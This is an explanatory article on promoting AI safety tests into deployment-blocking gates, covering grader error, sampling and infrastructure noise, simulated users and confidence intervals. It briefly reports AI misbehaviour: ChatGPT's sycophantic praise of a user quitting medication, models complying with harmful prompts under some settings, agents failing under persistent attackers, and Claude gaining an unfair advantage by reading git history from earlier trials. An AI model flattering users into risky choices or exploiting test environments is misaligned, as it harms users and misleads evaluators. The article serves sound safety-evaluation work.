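# Turning an exploratory AI safety test into a check that can block deployment

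## What a blocking safety gate is, and why live-model tests complicate it

A blocking safety gate is a set of automated checks that a new version of an AI system must pass before its developer deploys it, however well the version does elsewhere. The practice comes from ordinary software, where a continuous-integration pipeline (a program that rebuilds the product after every change and runs the tests) blocks a change that breaks something. Developers who build on large language models have adopted it, but a model's output varies from run to run, so the same version can pass a safety test and fail it five minutes later. Ordinary code mostly doesn't have this problem. Most of the hard questions about gates come from this variation: which tests should be able to block a release, how often to run them, and how many failures are too many.

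### From a finished change to a deployment

The version under test is called the candidate. A new candidate can result from new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before every conversation), a new tool that the model may call, or a change to the serving software that runs the model for its users. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) argues that most of what alters the behaviour of an agent (a model that works through several steps and acts through tools) originates outside the team that owns it, as when a provider retires a model version or somebody upstream changes a database's format. The paper proposes a method and reports no measurements on a live model, but its practical advice is sound. When a provider forces a move to a newer model, the team should test the move as a release, even if nobody has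 changed any code. Serving changes are probably the easiest to overlook. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced a period of intermittently degraded responses from its Claude models to three infrastructure bugs.

Between the finished change and the public come several rounds of checking, with the cheap and frequent ones first. Chrome for Developers' *Run evaluations*, Google's guidance for people who build web applications on language models, sets out one such order:

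- At every code merge, simple rules check the application's output on 10 to 30 fixed inputs.
- Alongside them, a second language model judges the output on about 30 inputs that cover the core of the product, six of them adversarial. The expected pass rate is 100%.
- Before a major deployment, about 1,000 fixed inputs go through the system.
- Each release candidate then faces 1,000 inputs drawn at random from a large unseen pool. If the scores fall below target or swing about, the instruction is not to deploy.
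- Human reviewers sign off last.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a comparable sequence for ChatGPT. Staff ran the candidate on mathematics, coding and chat datasets, and experienced colleagues talked to it. Safety evaluations came next, followed by an A/B test with a small share of users. OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as blocking, and these dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. It was also extending its tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block launches. A developer can therefore test every candidate and read the results carefully without having a rule for how those results affect the release.

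OpenAI's list also includes a different kind of assessment, which checks whether releasing a potentially frontier model could enable severe harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers carry out such assessments under a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities to look for and what precautions to take in response. These assessments happen less often than releases, and they can end in a judgement about overall risk instead of a pass or fail for a particular build. For example, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 raised the company's rating of misalignment risk because of uncertainty, even though Anthropic held that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". A check on a single release candidate does not produce that kind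 of result. A reworded system prompt would not normally trigger a new bioweapons assessment, but it could easily change how a chatbot talks to someone about their pills.

### One test case and its parts

That last possibility has a precedent. CNN (2025) reported that a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped their medication and gone on a "spiritual awakening journey" got the reply "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." The exchange took place in the few days before OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* (Gerken, BBC) notes that the account comes from the user's own Reddit post and that OpenAI declined to comment on it. Whether the account is exact hardly matters for its use as a test scenario.

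Suppose a developer decides that its chatbot must not encourage a user who announces a plan to stop prescribed medication. (The details and numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any company's published standard.) The developer writes a *test case*, which is one scenario with a defined input and a condition for passing. The input is a message from a user who feels well again and plans to stop taking an antidepressant on Monday without telling the doctor. The case passes if the reply neither praises the plan nor encourages the user to go through with it.

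Running this case once against the model is a *trial*. A *grader*, which can be code, a model or a person, decides whether the trial passed. Code that searches the reply for "proud of you" is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it misses all the other ways of cheering someone on. A second model with written instructions can recognise approval in any wording, but its verdicts vary somewhat. A human reader is the usual reference for checking both and costs the most. These terms are close to those in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which recommends code wherever it is sufficient.

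A *suite* is a collection of such cases. A medication suite might add a user who wants to halve an insulin dose. It should also include a user whose doctor has already agreed to a gradual reduction, for whom a stern warning would be a mistake. Anthropic makes the general point that one-sided tests produce one-sided behaviour. A chatbot that objected to every mention of stopping a drug would do perfectly on the first two cases, but it would also wrongly warn the third user.

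The developer cares about the *failure rate*, the share of trials of a case in which the model misbehaves in the long run, but can only estimate it. If the model encourages the user in 4 of 100 trials, the estimate is 4%, and another 100 trials will probably give a slightly different one. The *baseline* is the measured results of the version now deployed. Four failures in 100 trials suggest that a new version is worse if the deployed version had none, but better if it had 15.

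An *advisory check* runs on every candidate release and reports its result without blocking deployment. A *blocking gate* is a set of checks that a candidate must pass before deployment. Within the gate, a *hard fail* is a result that stops deployment by rule, regardless of the other results. Song uses an example with invented numbers to show why such a strict rule is useful. An edit to the prompt of an agent that moderates product reviews raises its overall score from 91.0% to 93.5%, but also makes it approve three reviews that contain personal data. The new version would ship if it were judged on its overall score, but a hard fail on personal data blocks it.

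A failed trial is easy to confuse with a hard fail, which blocks deployment. A trial fails when one reply encourages the user. Whether that failure blocks deployment depends on the rule, which might be "any failure in 20 trials" or "more than three in 100". The distinction seldom matters for ordinary software, where one run is usually enough to tell whether a test passes.

### Why one run does not settle it

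A function that adds up a daily dose should return 100 mg for two 50 mg tablets, and if it does so today it will do so on the next thousand runs. When such a test fails, it is reasonable to infer that somebody broke something. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, contrast this with agents, for which correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued". The same request can lead to different replies, several of them acceptable, and a test may pass and then fail with no change to the system. Each trial samples only one of the possible replies, so if a candidate encourages the medication user in one conversation out of ten, a single trial has a 90% chance of missing this.

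Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it both passes and fails on the same unchanged system. They regard flakiness as a fault in the test or its surroundings, and often respond by running the test again. The published release-testing rules for OpenShift, Red Hat's platform for running applications across many machines, allow most blocking jobs up to two retries. That is reasonable there because the aim is to detect near-permanent breakage, but the same rule would be dangerous in the medication case. If a chatbot encourages the user in 30% of conversations, a gate that allowed two retries and accepted any pass would let it through about 97% of the time.

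*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, departs from the usual view by treating non-determinism as a feature of the system under test, which the test framework has to accommodate. This seems right about the testing, but some variation is a defect. A chatbot can harmlessly phrase its caution differently each time. But if it is cautious in 19 conversations and delighted in the twentieth, a test that fails on one run in twenty is measuring the defect correctly, although a verdict based on a single run is unreliable.

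Live models differ from ordinary software in degree, since large software systems also have some randomness. OpenShift also has a small group of jobs that it runs many times in parallel and analyses statistically to detect, for example, a test whose pass rate has dropped from 99% to 85%. It treats these jobs as expensive and adds new ones only as exceptions. For a live model, repeated runs are normal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one run for a deterministic test of a single tool, 10 to 50 for a test of the agent's full loop, and 50 to 100 for adversarial tests. The pass condition also has to change. Huo and colleagues advise teams to define acceptance criteria in terms of the distribution of outcomes. In the medication case, each trial is still judged by "the reply must not encourage the user", but the release also needs a condition such as "the failure rate must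 not exceed 1%".

### False alarms and misses

When the standard is a rate and the evidence is a sample, the gate can make two kinds of error. It can block a candidate that meets the standard (a *false alarm*) or pass one that doesn't (a *miss*). Either can happen by chance, even with a perfect grader and no bugs.

Factory inspectors faced this problem long before AI developers did. An inspector who cannot test every item in a lot tests a sample of *n* and rejects the lot if more than *c* of them are defective. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the handbook of the US standards institute, calls the chance of rejecting an acceptable lot the producer's risk and the chance of accepting an unacceptable one the consumer's risk. In a safety gate, the candidate is the lot and each trial is an inspected item. Each risk is still named for the group that bears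 it, since a false alarm delays the developer's release and a miss lets an unacceptable candidate reach users.

Suppose the developer can run 20 trials of the medication case per candidate, and that a 1% failure rate is acceptable but a 10% rate is plainly not. A strict rule blocks a candidate after a single failure. It misses the bad candidate about 12% of the time, when all 20 trials happen to pass. It also blocks the good candidate about 18% of the time, because even a 1% failure rate sometimes produces a failure in 20 trials. A team tired of these false alarms might block only after two failures. The good candidate is then blocked less than 2% of the time, but the bad one gets through about 39% of the time. Because both rules use the same 20 replies, loosening the rule makes both candidates more likely to pass without giving the team any more information about either.

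This is why reducing one error tends to raise the other when the number of trials is fixed. Running more trials can reduce both. With 100 trials and a rule that blocks deployment at four or more failures, both errors in this example are below 2%. But that takes five times as many runs for each test case, and a suite may hold hundreds of cases. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, a paper from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, explains that the performance a tester requires and the risk the tester accepts determine how much testing is needed. (An OC, or operating characteristic, curve plots the chance of acceptance against the true share of defects.) A developer who has set neither cannot tell whether 20 trials are enough.

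A candidate with a failure rate between the two levels is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable. At a failure rate of 4%, for example, it would pass under the strict rule about 44% of the time. We can calculate that probability with statistics, but choosing the two levels means deciding how much harm to tolerate, and somebody has to do that before the results come in.

### The usual path of a test case

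A new test case normally starts in an *exploratory pack*, a set of cases that the team runs to learn from and that cannot block deployment. If the case seems to catch a real problem, the team runs it often enough to measure a failure rate, at least on the current version. It then becomes an advisory check, and each candidate adds to the record of how the check behaves with and without a real problem. The check gains the power to block only after this, through *promotion*, and loses it through *demotion* if it becomes unreliable or stops testing anything that matters. Ordinary software has had these tiers for some time. OpenShift calls them "informing" and "blocking" and expects a job to prove stable in the first before it enters the second. The Kubernetes project, whose software OpenShift builds on, uses the same terms, and Elder (2025), in *Updating release blocking & informing alpha/beta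 coverage*, proposed moving one of its jobs from informing to blocking. Anthropic describes something similar for agents, whose capability tests "graduate" into a regression suite once the pass rate is high. Promoting a safety test case is harder because the team must first work out how much of the variation in its results comes from the model and how much from the test.

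## Where the noise in a live-model test comes from

Two trials of the medication case can come out differently for reasons that have nothing to do with the chatbot. A second model may play the user, the exchange runs on machines that can stall or crash, and a grader turns the transcript into a pass or a fail. Some of the variation is still real behaviour. If the chatbot encourages one user in fifty to stop an antidepressant, it will do so at about that rate after release too. The rest is test noise, which comes from the test's own machinery and which users never meet, such as a grader misreading a careful reply. The team wants to measure the first and get rid of the second, but in a column of passes and fails they look the same. (The medication figures in this section are again illustrative.)

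Running more trials helps only with errors that raise the measured failure rate as often as they lower it, since these mostly cancel out. If an error always shifts the rate in the same direction, 10,000 trials would give a more precise estimate that is still wrong.

### Token sampling and temperature

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how the software draws. At 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged, at lower values it favours the likelier tokens more strongly, and at 0 it always takes the likeliest, which is called greedy decoding. An early draw can shape the rest of the reply. For example, a reply that opens with "Congratulations" will probably continue in a congratulatory tone.

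In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often sampling changes a safety decision. The study sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models under 20 sampling settings each (five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1), which produced 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The share of prompts that received more than one label ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B to 27.7% for Qwen3 8B. The abstract describes these as prompts that a model refuses under some settings and complies with under others, but the count also includes prompts that moved only between refusal and partial help. Labels changed more often between seeds at temperature 1 (19.6% of prompts) than at temperature 0 (9.5%), in results that appear to cover Llama 3.1 8B alone.

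The four models are small, at 7 to 12 billion parameters, and ran without the system prompt a deployed product would normally have. The grader is probably the more serious limitation. When Llama 3.1 70B graded the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts changed label, compared with 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku graded them. The two graders agreed on 89% of the replies in the paper's main comparison, and Larsen had no human labels to show which was right. Because a prompt counts as unstable if the label changes anywhere in its 20 replies, a grader that mislabelled one reply in a hundred at random would make about 18% of perfectly stable prompts look unstable. Larsen's graders ran at temperature 0, so their mistakes were probably less scattered than that, but the 18 to 28% almost certainly includes some grader noise.

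Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, because three runs matched the majority label of all 20 runs in 95% of cases, compared with 92.4% for a single run. But the majority label is the wrong target for a release gate, because a prompt that draws 19 refusals and one full answer counts as "refuse", and the team needs to know about the full answer.

The closest result for a 2026 frontier model comes from Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, a benchmark in which agents with tools face persistent attackers. They repeated each configuration (one scenario paired with one attack) and counted it as failed if any run ended in an unsafe outcome. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3% of configurations in one run, 8% within five and 11% within ten. If every configuration had the same 3% risk of failure in each run, about 26% would have failed within ten, so the failures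 must be concentrated in a minority of them. The figures aren't directly comparable with Larsen's because the attacker is a language model that adapts to the agent's replies. Two runs may therefore follow different conversations, and the results combine variation from both models.

Sampling variation is easy to detect, because a team can hold everything else fixed and send the same input again. With more trials, the observed failure rate approaches the model's true rate. Setting the temperature to 0 for the test changes what the team measures. If the product runs at temperature 1 and encourages 5% of users, a test at temperature 0 may well find no failures, because the model picks the most likely token at each step. Some models don't allow this setting. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) notes that current Claude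 models reject the temperature parameter.

### Servers and batch sizes

Greedy decoding doesn't make the output fully repeatable either. Computers round off after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its last digits. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order in which their fast routines add numbers depends on the shape of the batch. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on how many other requests arrived at that moment. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply builds on that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*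 (2025) found that the number and type of processors also affect the output at the commonly used 16-bit precision.

These differences don't affect all replies equally. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one near 0 or 1. A model that refuses firmly should therefore be affected much less than one that wavers. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested refusals directly. Changing the mix of requests in a batch had no detectable overall effect, though a few individual decisions flipped, more of them towards unsafe replies than safe ones. The flips disappeared when the server used routines whose results don't depend on the batch. But the test could only detect shifts of about 4.7 percentage points or more, so it could miss one large enough to push a model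 past a 1% failure limit.

Long agent runs leave more room for small differences to grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on a coding benchmark. Single-run scores had a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points, even at temperature 0.

A team that controls its own server can detect the effect by sending the same prompts at temperature 0, first alone and then under load, and comparing the replies word for word. The effect averages out if the trials run in the same mix of batches as real traffic. A test that always runs on an idle server measures something slightly different from the product under daytime load, and running more trials on the idle server will not correct the difference.

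### A model that changes behind its name

Many providers offer an alias, a general model name that points to whichever version is current. When the provider points the alias to another version, the next trial tests a different model even though the team changed nothing. Running more trials can hide the change if the results are pooled. If 50 trials at a 1% failure rate come before the switch and 50 at 9% come after it, the pooled estimate will be around 5%, although neither version fails at that rate.

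The change may also be invisible from outside. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* could not determine whether differences between repeated runs on Claude models came from sampling or from silent updates on the server. The model that answers may also not be the one named in the request. According to the same paper, Anthropic's recommended production set-up for Claude Fable 5 falls back on Opus 4.8 after a refusal. Faults in the serving software, like Anthropic's in 2025, can change behaviour without a new model version.

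The best protection is to request a fixed, dated version where the provider offers one, and to log any version identifier returned with each reply. A team can also run a small set of prompts every day against an unchanged configuration and look for a jump in the results on a particular date. If it alternates between the candidate and the baseline within the same hours when comparing them, a change on the server is likely to affect both.

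### The test environment

An agent usually works in a container, a sealed-off workspace with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Keeping thousands of containers running is hard even for large developers. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini.

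Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this noise by running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different resource limits. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks when the system killed every container that went over the recommended allowance, 2.1% at three times the allowance and 0.5% with no cap. The score rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest setting to the loosest, but only some of this was noise. Up to three times the allowance, the score stayed within its margin of error because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra memory let the agent use more resource-intensive methods, which made the test easier. Anthropic also saw pass rates vary with the time of day, but did not measure this formally.

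A crash counts against the model in a capability test, but it can count in the model's favour in a safety test, since the container may crash before the agent can delete the customer's records. Asif and colleagues give such runs a separate outcome, "indeterminate", which seems right. It is reasonable to repeat a run if the crash was unrelated to the agent's actions, but not if, for example, the agent ran out of memory while copying the entire customer database.

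Trials can also affect one another. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of changes to the code) left by earlier trials. Leftover files and exhausted memory can have the opposite effect and make several trials fail together. Repetition doesn't average this out, because twenty trials that share one full disk provide little more information than a single trial, and launching more at once may make the problem worse. Running each trial in a fresh environment removes most of the problem. The rest tends to show up in the logs as timeouts, killed processes, or failures that cluster on one machine or in one hour.

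### The simulated user

A single fixed message can't show what the chatbot does when the user pushes back, so many tests have a second language model play the user. Random variation in that model's wording averages out over repeated runs, but the effect of its general character does not. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate differed by nearly nine points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the customer.

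Simulated users also differ consistently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more uniform and more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when the conversation went wrong. In the medication case, a simulated user might accept the chatbot's first caution and thank it, while a real user would say that the pills make them feel numb and ask again. The test would then miss any failure that appears only under pressure, no matter how many trials the team ran.

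The agent's results may not show this. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent, and the most common failure it found barely showed in the agent's score. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give more favourable feedback to one chosen agent. This shifted the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three sets of automated simulator checks it studied detected the bias. A team is probably better off running the same cases with two or three different simulators and reading a sample of transcripts to see whether the "user" kept to the scenario. It should also use the same simulators for the baseline and the candidate.

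### The grader

Saberidokht, an engineer at Airbnb, reports in *From weeks to a day* that the same model grader drifts by about 1% between runs on the same data. Taking a majority vote over several gradings makes the verdict steadier, but Saberidokht points out that it converges on the grader's own tendency, which may be wrong. Airbnb stored each verdict and reused it whenever the same output came up again under the same grader settings. This makes the results repeatable, but it also repeats any mistakes. It would help less with a chatbot, whose long replies rarely repeat word for word.

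The systematic mistakes are often much larger. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tried a yes-or-no grader for successful attacks, and it flagged 61 to 70% of the replies to harmless prompts, where no attack had taken place. What the grader gets to see matters too. In the benchmark by Asif and colleagues, grading on the final response alone missed 22% of the unsafe outcomes. Code that checked the agent's executed actions, combined with a model that read the transcript, missed only 3%. (The reference labels came from a fuller version of the same process, so these figures show agreement with that process and don't independently establish accuracy.)

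Code can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench until a researcher at Anthropic found several faults, including a rule that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. The score rose to 95% with the faults fixed and a less restrictive program around the model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. A broken task can return the same wrong verdict on every trial, so repeating it only makes the verdict look reliable. Reading transcripts is the way to find broken tasks, especially transcripts of cases that always fail or always pass.

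### How grader error distorts a low failure rate

Even a good grader can badly distort the result when failures are rare. A trial can end up marked as a failure in two ways. Either the model misbehaved and the grader caught it, or the model behaved well and the grader flagged it wrongly. Adding the two gives:

**observed failure rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-flag rate**

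Suppose that the chatbot encourages the medication user in 0.5% of trials, and that the grader catches 95% of bad replies and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. In 1,000 trials, the grader will flag an average of 4.75 of the roughly 5 bad replies and 19.9 of the 995 good ones. The observed failure rate is then about 2.5%, five times the true rate, and only about 19% of the flagged replies are real failures. More trials don't help, even if the grader's mistakes are purely random, because good replies still outnumber bad ones 199 to 1. The same grader would distort the result far less if the true rate were 10%. The observed rate would then be 11.3%, and 84% of the flagged replies would be real failures.

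If a test wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses, a chatbot that never misbehaves would still have about a 33% chance of failing a gate that allows no failures in 20 trials.

If the team knows how often the grader errs, it can work backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the terms used here, it is the formula above solved for the true rate:

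**true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)**

In the example, (2.465% − 2%) ÷ (95% − 2%) recovers the true failure rate of 0.5%. But the team has to estimate the grader's two error rates from replies that people have labelled. In a sample of 200 good replies, this grader will wrongly flag about four, but three or five would not be unusual. Three would put the false-flag rate at 1.5% and the corrected failure rate at 1.0%, twice the true value. Five would put the corrected rate slightly below zero. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues propose accounts for this extra uncertainty.

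Comparing two models is riskier. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, and that it can mislead when both models share one estimate of the grader's errors. In one of Fiedler's case studies, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Something similar could easily happen at a gate. Suppose a new candidate has the same true failure rate as the baseline, 0.5%, but a warmer tone that the grader sometimes mistakes for approval, which raises the false-flag rate from 2% to 4%. The observed rate rises from 2.5% to 4.5%. Correcting it with the old false-flag rate gives 2.6%, so the candidate appears to fail five times as often as the baseline. The team therefore has to recheck the grader on each candidate's own replies.

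For rare failures, it may be simpler to have a person read every transcript the grader flags, which in the example is about 25 out of 1,000. A reliable reader will remove the false flags, so the only remaining errors are the 5% of real failures that the grader missed.

### Separating test noise from the model's behaviour

A team can trace most of the variation by changing one part of the test at a time. Suppose the grader flags 8 of 200 trials of the medication case. If the team grades the same 200 stored replies again, any verdict that changes is grader noise, because the replies have not changed. A person then reads the flagged replies and finds that three do encourage the user. If the logs show no crash in those three trials and the simulated user kept to its scenario, the model caused the failures, even if the next 20 trials all pass.

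*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) argues for treating such failures as random events with an expected number of incidents, where an engineer used to ordinary software might call the test flaky and set it aside. Three failures in 200 trials suggest a rate of about 1.5%. If 10,000 users a month had this conversation, the model would encourage roughly 150 of them to stop their medication. Larsen points out that someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If a model complies with a request only 5% of the time, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

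## Measuring a failure rate before setting a rule

The estimate of 1.5% from three failures in 200 trials is uncertain, because a model with a true rate of 0.5% or 4% could easily produce the same count. A team that wants to enforce a limit of 1% therefore needs a range around the estimate as well as the estimate. The width of that range depends mostly on how many independent trials the team has run. (The medication figures in this section are illustrative, and the ranges assume that the grader's verdicts are right.)

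### When every trial passes

The most common early result is that a team runs a new test case a few times and nothing goes wrong. Suppose the chatbot encourages the medication user with probability *p* in each trial. One trial then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and if the trials are independent, all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 20 trials, this gives the 12% chance of missing a model that fails 10% of the time, and the chance falls to 1% for a model that fails 20% of the time. Somewhere between the two is the rate at which a clean result has exactly a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

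**95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small clinical studies in which no patient has the side effect being measured. If the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be less than 5%.

| Trials, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
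|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The shortcut in the last column comes from taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for reviewers of drug trials, recommends it for samples above 30.

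The upper limit is easy to misread as an estimate of the failure rate. After five clean runs, the model's true failure rate may well be zero, but five runs are too few to rule out 45%. The limit also applies separately to any subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and sex groups in drug trials. If a team has 300 clean trials but only 20 were in Spanish, its limit for Spanish speakers is 14%.

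A team can also use the formula to plan how many trials to run. To show a failure rate below 1%, it needs 299 trials without a failure, and to show a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. If it allows one failure, the 1% claim takes 473 trials, and if it allows two, 628. These figures hold only if the team fixes the number of trials in advance. It needs a different calculation if it might stop early, or if it might add trials after a failure until the total looks acceptable.

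The 95% confidence level is a convention, and early work may not need it. Carter and Woolson argue that a pilot study can accept a higher risk of error because it only decides whether to run a proper trial of a treatment. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin suffer permanent hearing loss. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. An exploratory pack has much the same purpose, so seven or ten trials per case may be enough, but a case that can block a release needs more.

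### When some trials fail

The textbook range for a proportion is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors of this type for language-model tests, based on the central limit theorem (the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve). For 3 failures in 200 trials, the standard error is 0.86 percentage points and the range runs from −0.2% to 3.2%. The lower end is impossible, because a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the range shrinks to a single point, which would imply that even five trials without a failure prove the model never fails.

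Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the method on simulated results for which they knew the true rate. At 100 observations, the textbook 95% range contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller samples. Bootstrapping, which estimates the uncertainty by redrawing from the observed results, also performed poorly. (If all the results are passes, every redraw is all passes too.)

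Those simulations spread the true rates evenly between 0 and 100%. Safety failures are usually rare, and the textbook method is much worse at low rates. With a true failure rate of 1% and 100 trials, its range contains the true rate only about 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of samples have no failures. Miller's planning example calls for about 1,000 questions, so the two papers differ more on the small, specialised tests that a release team is likely to write than on large benchmarks.

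Two other intervals avoid these problems. The *Wilson interval* contains every possible rate for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate instead of from the estimate. With *p* as the observed rate and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

**[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

For 3 failures in 200, *p* is 0.015 and *z*²/2*n* is 0.0096, so the centre before division is 0.0246. The term after the ± sign is 0.0194, and the divisor is 1.019. The interval is therefore 0.5% to 4.3%.

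The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end, 4.3%, is the failure rate at which three or fewer failures in 200 would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end, 0.3%, is the rate at which three or more would have a 2.5% chance.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval for general use because the Clopper-Pearson interval tends to be wider than necessary. That seems right for routine reports on advisory checks. But the Wilson interval is an approximation, and for some failure rates a 95% Wilson interval contains the true rate less than 95% of the time. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for every rate, so it is the safer choice when a release depends on a claim such as "below 5%". In this example the choice hardly matters, because the upper ends of the two intervals agree. SciPy, a free Python library, can calculate either interval in one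 line of code.

Both intervals split the 5% error probability between their two ends, while the table of clean results puts all of it at the upper end. Software that computes a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval therefore gives an upper limit of 17% for 20 clean trials, compared with 14% in the table. A team that cares only about the upper limit can use the one-sided version, which gives 3.8% for 3 failures in 200 trials.

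A limit of 1% lies inside both intervals, so 200 trials can't show whether this model meets it. If the observed rate stayed at 1.5%, the team would need about 1,500 trials before the Wilson interval excluded 1%. Telling apart two similar low rates takes many trials, and a team may decide that it can only feasibly check a looser limit.

### Thirty prompts with ten trials each

Pooling the trials from every prompt in a suite can hide a high failure rate on a few of them. Suppose a medication suite has 30 prompts, each with 10 trials. The model passes every trial on 27 prompts and fails five of the ten trials on each of the other three. That makes 15 failures in 300 trials, a pooled rate of 5%, even though the rate on those three prompts is 50%.

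If the 300 trials were independent, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points. But once a prompt has failed a few times, another failure on it is much more likely than a failure on one of the other 27, so the tenth trial of a prompt adds less information than the first trial of a new one. Miller warns that this makes a standard error pooled over all answers invalid. The solution is to average the trials for each prompt first, then calculate the standard error from the 30 averages. Here it comes to 2.8 points, about what 60 independent trials would give.

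Survey statisticians summarise this loss in the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

In this formula, *m* is the number of trials per prompt, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between trials of the same prompt. If ρ is 0, all prompts fail equally often, and the 300 trials count as 300 independent trials. If ρ is 1, each prompt always passes or always fails, and the 300 trials count as 30. In the example, ρ is about 0.42, so the design effect is 4.8.

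Whether to make this correction depends on what the team wants to know. If it cares only about these 30 prompts, for instance to see whether a candidate does worse on them than the baseline, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. If it wants to say something about medication questions in general, the 30 prompts are a sample and the correction is necessary. The difference is large even when all 300 trials pass:

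- For the average over these 30 prompts, the upper limit is 1%.
- For any single prompt, which had only 10 trials, it is 26%.
- For medication prompts in general, it is 9.5%. If the model always failed on 9.5% of such prompts, a random draw of 30 would still miss all of them 5% of the time.

More trials on the same prompts soon add little precision to the estimate of the general rate. In the example with 15 failures, doubling the trials to 20 per prompt would lower the standard error only from 2.8 to about 2.7 points, while spending the same money on 30 new prompts would lower it to about 2.0. Miller works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but more repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds.

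Lowering the temperature doesn't avoid this problem. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. Its answers stop varying between runs, but the variance between questions triples, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce the total variance.

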